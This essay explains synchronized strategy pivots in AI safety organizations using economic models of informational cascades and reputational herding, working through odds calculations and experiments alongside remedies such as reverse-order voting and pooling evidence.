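# Informational cascades and reputational herding in research communities: explaining synchronized pivots in AI safety

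## Why research organizations may change course together

Several organizations in a research field sometimes change strategy in the same direction within a short time, such as a few months. This is a *synchronized pivot*, whatever the cause. Companies' investments and stock analysts' forecasts also shift together, and since about 1990 economists have built formal models of how this can happen even when everyone involved is thinking clearly.

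AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, has many possible examples of organizations changing course together. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, announced in March 2025 in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Eight months later the British government research agency ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why one of its programmes had dropped a plan to pay for specialised AI systems. Both gave much the same reason, that AI had advanced faster than they had expected. Organizations that make similar moves like these may all have had good evidence, copied one another, or been afraid of standing out.

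*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has only about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical. Some work at nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and others work on safety teams at AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the nonprofit work, and the largest of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Nearly everyone plans around *timelines*, forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, because a project that needs ten years to produce results is not much use if such AI is five years away.

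In the autumn of 2026, several observers disagreed about why so many voices in the field had begun to sound alike. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that warnings had become far more urgent within weeks, and that the most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Wang's student paper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), attributed the calls for a slowdown to a premeditated campaign by a network of funders, nonprofits and advocacy groups. This is an allegation and should not be treated as established. The blogger Scott Alexander described a swing in the community's conventional wisdom since about 2023, and complained in *Against SURA* (2026) that the field had gone too far towards seeking a global pause in AI development and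 that older members now scorn any planning for a world where the pause never comes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* answered that there is no consensus on focusing exclusively on a pause, so the convergence itself needs checking before herding is used to explain it.

These are all impressions. No published study appears to test the economists' explanations on AI safety organizations, so applying them there means reasoning by analogy from investors and fund managers.

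### Signals and odds

In the models, actors use two kinds of evidence. A *private signal* is evidence that one actor has and others cannot see directly, such as an unpublished experiment. *Social information* is what an actor learns by watching others or talking to them.

Suppose a research team gives a new line of work even odds of succeeding, or 1:1. It runs a pilot study that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. A positive result is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if the work will succeed as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by 7/3 gives 7:3, which is a probability of 70%. A second, independent positive result of the same quality raises the odds to 49:9, or about 84%. If the second result is negative, the team multiplies the odds by 3/7 instead, which returns them to 1:1.

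*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, gives the general rule. An actor who starts from even odds and sees one favourable signal of accuracy *p* should believe with probability *p* that the signal is correct. Opposite signals of equal accuracy cancel, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Five results for and three against give the same probability as two for and none against.

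The multiplication only works if the signals are independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, knowing one signal's error doesn't help you predict another's. Independence matters a lot for social information. Rodriguez (2026), in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, urged listeners to move into AI safety work partly because a growing number of experts, some of them recent sceptics, think progress could speed up dramatically within a year. If those experts reached that view separately, each one should shift a listener's odds. If they all reached it by reading the same report, together they provide something closer to one signal, however many experts there are.

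A *herd* is a run of actors who all choose the same action from some point on. The term covers any such run, whatever its cause and whether or not the choice is good. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if every actor could see every predecessor's signal, a herd would still eventually form, and it would be on the right choice.

Research teams can make worse decisions when they copy each other's choices without seeing the evidence behind them. Suppose nine teams each run a pilot that independently has a 70% chance of pointing to the right choice. If they pool their results and go with the majority, they will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them copy whichever team moved first, the whole field will be right only 70% of the time, because the results of the other eight pilots go unused.

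### Two ways to set one's own evidence aside

In an *informational cascade*, an actor's best choice is the same whatever its private information, because information from others outweighs it. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, imagine 100 investors, of whom 20 think an emerging market is worth entering and 80 do not. If they pooled their views, they would all stay out. But they decide at different times and see only one another's decisions. If the first few to decide happen to be optimists, some of the pessimists revise their beliefs and invest, and more then follow. Most of the 100 can end up investing, even though none of them is timid or careless. Similarly, a small nonprofit that got disappointing results from piloting a method might see that three respected groups have adopted it and infer that they probably know something. The nonprofit then adopts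 the method too, and other organizations can't tell from that decision that its pilot went badly.

*Reputational herding* means copying others against one's own evidence because deviating would lower an evaluator's opinion of one's ability. Here, an *evaluator* is whoever judges an actor's ability and controls its future, such as a funder, an employer or a senior colleague, rather than someone who tests AI models, as the word often means in AI safety. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) gave the classic account in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, in which managers mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantive private information. This is bad for society but sensible for a manager who worries about reputation in the labour market. As Bikhchandani and Sharma put it, conformity "preserves the fog" around how good the manager is. A research lead who rejects the fashionable programme and turns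 out to be wrong looks incompetent, while one who joined it and was wrong made the same mistake as many others.

The two accounts can look identical from outside, but they differ in what the actor believes. In a cascade, a nonprofit thinks it is making the best choice given everything it knows, and would defend that choice in private. In reputational herding, a research lead may think the whole programme is a mistake and still join to protect their reputation.

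### Simpler explanations

Neither account should be the default, because at least three more ordinary causes produce the same pattern.

A *common shock* is public evidence or an event that gives many actors the same reason to change course without copying each other. ARIA's explanation of its pivot fits this definition. David Dalrymple, who directs the programme, said that every frontier model (the most capable of its time) over the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. The decision to stop came out of a conversation with a colleague and the agency's chief technology officer. He did not cite any other organization's choice as a reason. I think this is some evidence of a common shock, but it is limited because an organization that had followed its peers would probably point to the same measurements.

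An apparent common shock can also leave people with different information. METR's November 2026 report reached everyone at once, but Mother Jones noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important data in it, so readers all saw the same conclusion and each had to decide how far to trust it. Bikhchandani and Sharma treat this sort of judgement as private information, giving the example of an investor who wonders whether a government has doctored its economic statistics. People who read the same document can therefore still hold different private signals about it and copy one another's verdict.

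*Payoff complementarity* means that a choice becomes more worthwhile in itself when others make it too. The standard example, which Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003) also use in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, is email, which is more useful when other people have it too. Among AI companies, the obvious case is a pause. A company that stops development alone loses ground to its rivals, but it loses much less if they stop too, which is why the fallback plan Alexander describes has the leading safety-minded companies pausing together. Research groups face milder versions of this effect. For example, a method becomes more useful once other people build software for it and train students in it. Ignoring such effects in research would be a mistake, although Bikhchandani and Sharma treat them as unimportant for herding in financial markets, apart from cases like bank runs.

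A *shared funder* can also lead organizations to change course together. If one foundation pays for many organizations and changes its priorities, its grantees may all move in the same quarter without watching one another. This condition plausibly holds in AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving put about $400 million into the field in 2025, compared with $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. It projects that the gap will narrow in relative terms in 2026, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview, though many of its figures are best guesses.

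A dominant funder can influence its grantees through money, as when it announces a programme and organizations apply for it, or through its judgement of their ideas. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) reports sitting in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He runs a donor advisory and a fund of his own, and says readers should discount his argument accordingly. An organization that asks this question is treating the funder as an evaluator. If it then copies its peers against its own evidence in order to look sound, the shared funder is part of the reputational herding, not an alternative explanation to it.

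### Intentional and "spurious" herding

Bikhchandani and Sharma mainly distinguish between intentional and "spurious" herding. An investor herds intentionally if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but stays out on learning that they stayed out, or the other way round. Herding is spurious when people who face similar problems with similar information reach similar decisions. In their example, a sudden rise in interest rates makes shares less attractive, so everyone sells some. This looks like intentional herding, but each investor would have sold without knowing what the others did.

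Differences in what actors are able to do can also make independent choices look like herding. In a second example from the paper, foreign investors can choose between the domestic market and markets abroad, while domestic investors can use only their own. When prospects abroad get worse, the foreigners all buy into the domestic market and the locals all sell to them, so each group looks like a herd even though nobody has copied anybody. Something similar could easily happen in AI safety. Mother Jones pointed out that groups like METR get inside access only at the discretion of the AI companies, so if a company began granting access, several groups might start the same kind of study in the same month.

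Under this distinction, cascades and reputational herding are intentional, while common shocks produce spurious herding. Payoff complementarity is harder to classify. Hirshleifer and Teoh count it as a form of herding because the actor responds to what others do, but the actor need not ignore any evidence. On the question of whether a field is discarding information, I think payoff complementarity belongs with the harmless cases until someone shows otherwise.

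The two sides are hard to tell apart in practice. Bikhchandani and Sharma say that separating them may even be impossible, because many factors can affect a decision and the motive behind it rarely shows in the data. Hirshleifer and Teoh complain that practitioners and journalists are much too quick to treat a wave of similar corporate decisions as proof of irrational herding, when companies may just be responding to changed conditions. A sudden shift doesn't prove irrationality either, because in some models fully rational firms wait a long time and then rush in together with no obvious trigger.

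It is still worth trying to tell the causes apart, because the right response depends on the cause. A common shock is no reason for alarm. The organizations have learned something true, or at least well supported, and one that holds out to prove its independence will just be wrong for longer. Informational cascades and reputational herding both discard private evidence, but at different points. Actors in a cascade have no motive to hide what they know, so it should help if they publish negative results and state their own views before hearing anyone else's. Asking this of people who are protecting a reputation will do little, because they are afraid to publish dissenting results. Evaluators have to fix that problem by judging people on their reasoning and not only on whether they agree with respected peers.

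If a shared funder caused the pivot, neither remedy addresses that cause. Lewars wants several large funders instead of one, so that a single foundation's blind spot doesn't become everyone's. He concedes that this might not help much if the new foundations hire from the same pool of like-minded people.

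## How an informational cascade forms and breaks

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how an informational cascade can form even among people who reason perfectly.

In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour. Each person sees what everyone earlier chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. Adopting costs 1/2 and yields either 1 or 0, which are equally likely at the start, so adopting is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of getting 1 is above 1/2. Each person also has a private signal about which it will be, which is right with probability *p*, independently of everyone else's. Anyone who puts the probability of getting 1 at exactly 1/2 tosses a coin.

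Suppose research organizations decide one after another whether to pivot to a new research programme. Each has run a pilot study that is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6). A positive pilot multiplies the odds of success by 3/2, and a negative one by 2/3.

### One organization at a time

The first organization's only evidence is its own pilot. It pivots if the result is positive and keeps its current agenda if the result is negative, so observers can infer the result from its decision.

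If the first organization pivots, the second starts from odds of 3:2 that the programme will succeed. If its own pilot is also positive, the odds rise to 9:4 and it pivots. If its pilot is negative, the two results cancel and it tosses a coin. It will therefore pivot with probability 0.8 if the programme is going to succeed (0.6 for a positive pilot, plus half of 0.4 for the coin), and with probability 0.7 if the programme is going to fail. Its pivot is weaker evidence than the first organization's because it multiplies the odds by only 8/7, instead of 3/2.

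If the second organization does pivot, the third starts from odds of 3/2 × 8/7, or 12:7. A negative pilot lowers the odds to 8:7, a probability of about 53%. That is still better than even, so the third organization pivots. It would also pivot after a positive pilot, so it is in a cascade, where its own pilot doesn't affect its decision.

The fourth organization knows that the third would have pivoted regardless, so it learns nothing from the third's pivot. It starts from the same 12:7 and faces the same decision, as does every organization after it.

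| Organization | Odds before its own pilot | After a positive pilot | After a negative pilot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1:1 | 3:2 | 2:3 | Follows its pilot |
| Second, after one pivot | 3:2 | 9:4 | 1:1 | Pivots, or tosses a coin |
| Third, after two pivots | 12:7 | 18:7 | 8:7 | Pivots either way |
| Fourth, after three pivots | 12:7 | 18:7 | 8:7 | Pivots either way |

Similarly, two decisions to stay put start a cascade of staying put. If the first two organizations choose differently, observers can tell that their pilots gave opposite results. These results cancel out, so the third organization starts from the same position as the first.

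### How often the herd is right

The first two organizations choose differently only if their pilots disagree and the coin then lands against copying. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.24, so they make the same choice 76% of the time. If no cascade has started yet, each later pair has the same 76% chance of starting one. On average, fewer than three organizations decide before a cascade begins, and the chance that ten organizations will decide without starting one is below 0.1%.

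The cascade is often wrong. If the programme is going to succeed, the first two organizations both pivot with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2 = 0.48, and both stay put with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 = 0.28. The chance of ending up in the correct cascade is the first of these as a share of the two together:

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)) = 0.48/0.76 ≈ 0.63

An organization that relied only on its own pilot would be right 60% of the time. Also watching the rest of the field would raise that by only about three percentage points.

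Pooling the pilot results would be much more accurate than copying choices. A majority of 11 such results is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare how much each method improves on the accuracy of a single signal. Copying choices achieves less than half the improvement of perfect pooling even when signals are very accurate, and almost none of it when they are poor. At *p* = 0.6, it achieves about 8% of it.

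Some wrong cascades occur because the second organization flips a coin when the odds are even. If it always trusted its own pilot in that case, two matching choices would reveal two matching pilots, and the cascade would be right 69% of the time instead of 63%. According to the survey, a little overconfidence can therefore be useful to a group, because someone who slightly overrates their own evidence acts on it, which reveals that evidence to everyone later in the queue.

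The outcome also depends on who goes first. Suppose four organizations each run a pilot, and two get positive results and two get negative ones. Everyone pivots if the organizations with positive results decide first, and nobody does if those with negative results decide first. Economists call this *path dependence*, and because of it two research communities with identical evidence can settle on opposite programmes. If the four had shared their results, the evidence would have cancelled out and a fifth organization would have relied on its own pilot.

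Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest in the 1992 paper that tonsillectomy spread this way. In 1938, surgeons in some English regions removed tonsils at half the national rate, while surgeons in others removed them at three times the national rate, and investigators could find no explanation except local medical opinion. This fits a cascade, but local opinion could also come from where doctors trained or from pressure to conform. The authors also expect a scientific theory's acceptance to depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters, because even physicists can carefully check the evidence for only a few major theories.

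### Banerjee's model

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same conclusion. In his example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and the prior odds favour A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have a signal that B is better, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, which leaves only the prior odds, so she goes to A as well. Everyone behind her does the same. If she had followed her own signal, the third person would have learned what it was and gone to B, and so would everyone else. Joining the herd is the best choice for the person who joins, but it deprives everyone behind her of information, a harm Banerjee calls a *herd externality*.

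In his formal model, people choose from a continuous range of options instead of two. Only one option has any payoff, and options close to it have none. Some people have no signal and copy someone who has already chosen. Observers can't tell them apart from people who have evidence. Once two people have picked the same option, newcomers generally follow them unless their own signal matches another option that someone has already chosen. That other option must then be right, because two wrong signals would almost never match.

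Let α be the probability that a person has a signal and β the probability that a signal is right. The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people try, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half of the people have a signal and 60% of signals are right, this comes to 25%. If they all chose without seeing each other's choices, someone in a large population would almost certainly find it.

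I think this version is closer to how a research field works, because there are many possible agendas and most people have tested none of them. Banerjee lists academics who move to a "hot" topic among his examples, and he asks whether the academic reward for being first would stop them from herding. An extra prize for the first person to find the right option helps a bit, because people who have evidence hold out longer before joining a crowd. But people without evidence still copy, and the crowd can eventually become large enough that even a well-informed researcher gives up on the prize and joins it.

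### Why small news can break a cascade

In the queue of organizations, the odds stay at 12:7 whether three have pivoted or three hundred. Cascades are therefore *fragile*, meaning they tend to break when a small amount of new public evidence arrives.

Suppose someone publishes a negative result that is as reliable as one pilot. The odds fall from 12:7 to 8:7. The next organization pivots if its own pilot is positive, but a negative pilot lowers its odds to 16:21 and it does not pivot. Its choice again depends on its own evidence, so the cascade has broken. Any negative public result that is more than about 53% accurate would be enough, so evidence weaker than a single pilot can undo the apparent agreement of hundreds of organizations. A latecomer with unusually good evidence can also break the cascade. In this example, an organization should trust its own pilot over the herd if that pilot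 is more than about 63% accurate.

Breaking a cascade doesn't always reverse it, because the old cascade resumes immediately if the next organization's pilot is positive. Working through the possible sequences at *p* = 0.6 shows that one negative public result of the same accuracy eventually reverses a mistaken pivot about 47% of the time and a correct one about 21% of the time.

The correct cascade is more likely to form when public news keeps arriving. In the 1992 paper's example, with *p* = 0.75, the correct cascade is in place by the thousandth person 81% of the time if no public evidence arrives. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

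An informational cascade breaks more easily than other kinds of conformity because its later adopters add no information. When people conform to avoid punishment, or because a choice benefits them more when others make it too, each new adopter gives the rest another reason to stay.

Real examples are harder to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village, where the share using a high-yielding hybrid seed rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. This may have been a cascade reversing, but the growers had also learned a lot about the corn by eating it, and might have given it up without copying one another.

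### Fads when the right choice can change

So far the right choice has stayed fixed. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the word *fad* for what can happen when it might change. In their example, signals are 90% accurate, and after 100 people have chosen, there is a 10% chance that a coin toss resets the right choice. Half of those tosses would leave it the same, so the chance that it changes is 5%.

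The 101st person can't see whether anything has changed. Before the possible change, the herd's choice was about 94% likely to be right. Afterwards this falls to just under 90%, slightly less than the accuracy of the person's own signal. The person therefore follows a contrary signal, which breaks the cascade even if the right choice hasn't changed. If the 102nd person also gets a contrary signal, the herd switches to the other choice. The chance of such a reversal is at least 9.35%, almost twice the chance that the right choice has changed. If people could see each other's signals, the chance of a reversal would be close to 5%.

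The 10% chance of a fresh toss in the example is only just enough to break the cascade, though. By the same arithmetic, the possibility of change breaks a cascade only if the chance of a fresh toss is above *p*(1 − *p*), which is 9% at 90% accuracy but 24% at 60% accuracy.

Huang (2022), in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, studies a world in which the right choice switches with the same small probability in each period. She builds on a 1998 result by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith that cascades in such a world still form but are always temporary, because old choices become less relevant until people go back to their own signals. Huang proves that in the long run, behaviour changes less often than private signals do but more often than the truth. In her example, signals are 80% accurate and the truth changes once every 100 periods on average. Behaviour changes more than once every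 44 periods on average, which is over twice as often as needed. AI safety is plausibly a setting like this, since the best research programme depends partly on what the newest AI systems can do.

*Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022) finds that even a tiny probability that the environment will change sharply limits how much people can gain from watching others. A group can keep up with such changes only if some members regularly act on new information, and people who only copy others don't provide any.

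### Fashion leaders and early announcements

Better information can also make a group's decisions worse. A *fashion leader* is someone whose private signals others believe are more accurate than their own.

Suppose the first organization's pilot is right 61% of the time, everyone else's is right 60% of the time, and they all know this. If the first organization pivots and the second has a negative pilot, pivoting is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the second pivots. Everyone after it does the same. The field then relies on one pilot and is right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when all the pilots are equally good.

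Now suppose the first organization's pilot is right only 59% of the time. The second organization trusts its own pilot over the first one's choice, so later organizations can infer both results. Organizations late in the queue then end up right about 66% of the time, five points more often than when the first pilot was right 61% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues think the best-informed organizations are more likely to act first than last. Every organization would like to wait and learn from the others, but waiting has drawbacks, and the organization with the best evidence has the least to gain from it.

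An early public announcement can cause the same harm as a fashion leader. If a report that is right 61% of the time comes out before anyone has decided, even the first organization follows it, and no pilot influences any choice. The first two organizations do slightly better than they would have without the report, but all later ones do worse.

Even a public announcement that carries almost no information can leave people worse off. In another example from the 1992 paper, signals can be bad, middling or good, and the announcement is right only 51% of the time. If the announcement is unfavourable, the first person starts rejecting on a middling signal as well as a bad one. The second person can no longer tell which signal led to a rejection, and their expected gain falls by about a quarter.

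The authors therefore doubt that health authorities should always hurry to publicise sketchy findings. Their example is oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowers cholesterol and fell out of favour when a new study contradicted them, before a later study suggested it was moderately effective. They have no such doubts about strong evidence, such as that on smoking. Once a cascade is under way, people's choices no longer reveal what they privately know, so publicising evidence can't make those choices less informative and everyone should welcome it.

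### Letting the least senior speak first

If well-informed people do harm by going first, one remedy is to have them go last. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that this order could lead to better decisions, but find it hard to see how it would arise on its own.

According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the Talmud has the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, vote in reverse order of seniority, and some present-day courts, including those of the US Navy, do something similar. A research group could easily copy this by asking its newest member for a view before the director gives one, which would also spare junior staff having to contradict the boss.

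The rule has limits because seniority isn't the same as accuracy, and junior members can start a cascade among themselves. According to the survey, cascades still tend to form quickly in this order unless each later speaker has better evidence than all the earlier speakers combined.

Whether it helps to have junior members vote first depends on how much better informed the senior member is. Suppose a panel of three decides by majority vote, and the two junior members are each right 60% of the time. If the senior member is right 61% of the time and votes first, the others follow and the panel is also right 61% of the time. If the junior members vote first, the panel is right about 63% of the time. But if the senior member is right 70% of the time, the panel is right 70% of the time when the senior member votes first and only 65% when the senior member votes last, because two junior members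 who agree can outvote the senior member.

Secret ballots do about as well or better in both cases, at 65% and 70%, because voters can't copy each other. The same idea applies outside committees. The 1992 paper advises patients who want a second opinion not to tell the second doctor what the first one thought. It also describes how several southern US states moved their presidential primaries to a single day, "Super Tuesday", to avoid the effects of voting in sequence.

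Banerjee proposes a version for a whole population, in which the first few people must choose without seeing each other's choices and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. In the example with 60% accurate pilots, the first 11 organizations would each be right 60% of the time, giving up at most about three percentage points of accuracy. The twelfth would see a majority that is right 75% of the time.

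## When cascades fail to form, and what experiments show

In the basic model, an organization either pivots completely or stays where it is. Its pilot costs nothing and is never decisive, nobody else sees the result, and it must decide as soon as its turn comes. Real research organizations fit these assumptions only loosely. Relaxing some of them prevents cascades, while relaxing others makes cascades worse.

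### Choices that come in degrees

Suppose organizations can split their budgets, and each gives the new programme a share equal to the probability that it will succeed. If pilots are right 60% of the time, the first organization spends 60% of its budget on the programme after a positive result and 40% after a negative one. If the first spends 60%, the second spends 69% after a positive result from its own pilot and 50% after a negative one. Anyone who sees the budgets can work out every pilot's result, so no evidence is lost and no cascade forms.

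Chari and Kehoe (2002, *On the Robustness of Herds*) treat this as one of two apparently devastating criticisms of the early models. (The other is that market prices reveal what traders know, which hardly applies to research agendas.) In their model, however, a project can have a fixed cost or a minimum useful size. Anyone pessimistic enough then invests nothing, and a budget of zero doesn't show how pessimistic they are.

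Rounding budgets can also hide results. Suppose organizations can only move their budgets in quarters, and each picks the step closest to its estimate. The first organization's estimate is 60% or 40%, and both round to 50%. The second organization therefore learns nothing from the first one's budget and is in the same position, so everyone stays at 50% forever. If budgets move in tenths instead, organizations can keep inferring each other's results until one kind of result outnumbers the other by six. The field then settles on the better option 92% of the time, compared with 63% when the choice is all or nothing.

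Bikhchandani and colleagues find the same uneven pattern in their 2021 survey. Adding a halfway option to a yes-or-no choice leads everyone to choose that option when signals are right 70% of the time, and 49 options work no better than three when signals are right 51% of the time.

Research groups move staff and money gradually, which counts against cascades. But outsiders rarely see the budget. They see an announcement that an organization now focuses on something, which looks much like a yes-or-no choice.

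### Evidence strong enough to override the crowd

In the running example, a small lead among earlier organizations outweighs the result of any single pilot, because every pilot provides equally weak evidence. A much stronger result could overturn even a much larger lead.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a theorem by Smith and Sørensen (2000) on whether a mistaken herd corrects itself. Private signals are *bounded* if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move a person's beliefs, and in that case even an endless queue of people can stay wrong forever. If signals are *unbounded*, extremely strong ones are rare but always possible, so someone in the queue eventually receives evidence that outweighs the herd, and people are certain to end up making the right choice.

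With bounded signals, a herd can also persist without a true cascade. In a *limit cascade*, each person would still break away if they saw a strong enough contrary signal, but the chance of seeing one shrinks so quickly that eventually nobody breaks away. An observer who sees only the choices couldn't tell this from a true cascade.

The theorem isn't very reassuring for a field as small as AI safety, because even with unbounded signals, the average wait until the last wrong choice can be infinite. We also can't check whether signals are unbounded, since a decisive result that almost never occurs looks the same in the data as one that can't occur. Decisive results seem possible in research, for example when a method plainly fails on the task it was meant for, but a failed pilot usually has several possible explanations, including poor execution.

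### When organizations publish their reasons

The most serious objection to applying this theory to research is that researchers explain their decisions. A cascade needs evidence to stay private, but research organizations that change course often publish long explanations. When Chari and Kehoe let investors in the basic model send each other messages, nobody gains by lying, so there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports their signal truthfully and no herd forms.

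This is a good objection, and anyone who blames a cascade for a pivot should be able to name the evidence that stayed hidden.

AI companies do keep many internal results confidential, including the data that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. Partial disclosure may not prevent wrong cascades. In one model that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, each person sees all earlier choices and the private signal of the person immediately before them, but wrong cascades still form, and some last forever.

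Seeing how earlier choices turned out doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose option A has a payoff of either 1 or −1, option B has a payoff of either 2 or −2, and everyone learns the payoff of any option that someone tries. If early evidence favours A and its payoff is 1, people may stick with A and never find out whether B's payoff is 2. Similarly, researchers can't learn from a programme's published successes how an untried alternative would have done.

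Published reasons can also be selective. An organization that has decided to pivot will naturally write about the evidence in favour. Readers who know that it ran a pilot can infer from its silence that the pilot went badly, but outsiders often don't know what it tried.

Decisions to stay put are even less visible, because few organizations announce that they considered and rejected a pivot. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only how many others have adopted something and don't know their own place in the order of decisions. In the model, a cascade of rejection can't start because nobody sees the rejections, and in a large population a cascade of adoption is certain, whether or not adopting is right. People who know they are deciding late can do better, because they can infer from a low count that many others declined. AI safety is small enough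 that organizations may often know who has stayed put, which should weaken this bias toward adoption.

### Counting one source many times

Readers of published reasons can also treat what several people say as independent evidence when those people drew on the same source, an error Bikhchandani and colleagues call *correlation neglect*. Eyster and Rabin (2010) model an extreme form, in which everyone assumes that each predecessor relied only on private evidence.

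The error grows quickly. Suppose each organization publishes its exact estimate of the odds, which ought to prevent a cascade. The second organization correctly combines the first one's estimate with its own pilot. The third treats both published estimates as separate evidence, although the second already includes the first, so it counts the first pilot twice. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth counts it 256 times, which gives the first pilot as much weight as the other nine combined.

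If the first pilot was positive and the next nine were negative, the tenth organization would put the chance of success at 50%. If each pilot is right 60% of the time, the correct figure is about 4%.

Double counting also removes the fragility of cascades. In the all-or-nothing queue, someone who reasons correctly puts the odds at 12:7 after ten pivots in a row, while someone who counts each pivot as a separate positive pilot puts them at about 58:1. One negative public result could break the cascade if people reason correctly, but if they double count, it would take ten to bring the odds back to even. A herd that survives bad news could therefore still have begun as a cascade, if its members don't realise how much the others copied.

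Bohren (2016), whose model the survey also covers, allows for milder errors. Some people in her model see earlier choices and others decide alone, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. If people are roughly right about how common copying is, they eventually learn the truth. If they underestimate it too much, they can become certain of something false. If they overestimate it too much, they never settle, because a few independent dissenters are enough to shake a correct consensus.

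Research organizations can trace shared evidence more easily than the people in these models, because published arguments usually cite their sources. If ten strategy documents cite the same measurement, a careful reader can count it once. This is much harder when people pass on conclusions in conversation, or when a podcast guest says that a growing number of experts now agree.

### When evidence costs something

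In the basic model every organization gets a free pilot. Suppose instead that a pilot costs a little. The first organization runs one, gets a positive result and pivots. If the second ran one too, a negative result would only bring the odds back to even, where pivoting and staying are equally good. A pilot couldn't improve the second organization's decision, so it isn't worth even a tiny cost. Every later organization is in the same position, so the whole field relies on one pilot and is right only 60% of the time.

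Bikhchandani and colleagues report that in several models, a group stops learning before it is certain of the truth, even if signals are unbounded or choices are continuous, unless there are always people who can investigate with almost no effort. As the group's shared belief improves, another investigation becomes less valuable but takes just as much effort. Likewise, if it takes any effort to ask predecessors why they made a choice, people eventually just copy the choice.

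Occasional mistakes in observing others' choices can make copying worse than ignoring everyone else. If the field misreads the first organization's choice 10% of the time, those who copy what they think they saw are right only 58% of the time. Each would do better by running their own pilot, but the improvement is too small to justify an expensive one. In that case, the few who deviate are better informed than the majority because they have looked at the evidence themselves, whereas in the basic model they are less informed.

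It can help if observing others takes effort or money, because early organizations then don't bother to look. This has much the same effect as Banerjee's proposal that the first few people choose without seeing each other's choices.

Serious pilots take months of staff time, so for research it is more realistic to assume that gathering evidence takes effort than that it takes none. But researchers have reasons to investigate beyond guiding their own next decision, because they can publish a result and get credit for it even if it wouldn't have changed their plans. A field that rewards such results will keep producing evidence for longer than the models predict.

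### Waiting, and then a rush

Research organizations choose when to pivot rather than acting in an assigned order, so they can wait to see what others do. In the running example, an organization with a positive pilot estimates a 60% chance of success, so pivoting immediately, at a cost of 1/2, has an expected gain of 0.10. If it could first see two more pilot results, it would pivot unless both were negative, and its expected gain would rise to about 0.124. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay reduces that gain by less than about a fifth.

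But the other organizations may be waiting too. In a model by Chamley and Gale (1994), which Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise, some investors get an opportunity to invest, and more of them get one when conditions are good. Each investor with an opportunity has a reason to wait and see how many others invest. If few do, the rest take this as bad news, and investment can stop altogether. Investors in the model generally wait too long.

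Waiting can also end in a rush. In a model by Zhang (1997), people know how good their own evidence is but not how good anyone else's is. The better their evidence, the less time they are willing to wait. Nobody acts until the person with the best evidence does, and then everyone else immediately follows. The rush depends on one person's signal and can start without any new public evidence.

Chari and Kehoe answer the objections to herding by letting investors choose when to act. Herds then return even if investment is continuous. Waiting brings information but delays the returns, and at some point the delay outweighs the value of more information, so investors commit while they still know fairly little. Herds can also persist under open communication if early movers earn more than late ones. Moving early has some similar advantages in research, such as being first to publish or to hire the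 few people with the right skills.

Of the models in cascade theory, these best fit a synchronized pivot because they explain why organizations might move within months of each other. The basic model explains only why they make the same choice. But a common shock can also set off a rush, so timing alone doesn't show whether a cascade or a shock caused it.

A sudden mass exit can be a sign that people have learned well. In a model by Caplin and Leahy (1994), firms keep receiving private evidence about their projects and can see when other firms quit. After a long quiet period, many quit at about the same time. By the end, the firms have enough evidence to know the truth, so the mass exit is correct.

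### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters can check for cascades directly because they know what each person saw. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), participants earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one draw from the urn, then announced a guess that later participants could hear. When the first guesses matched, later participants could rationally agree with them even if their own draws suggested the other urn. Such cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

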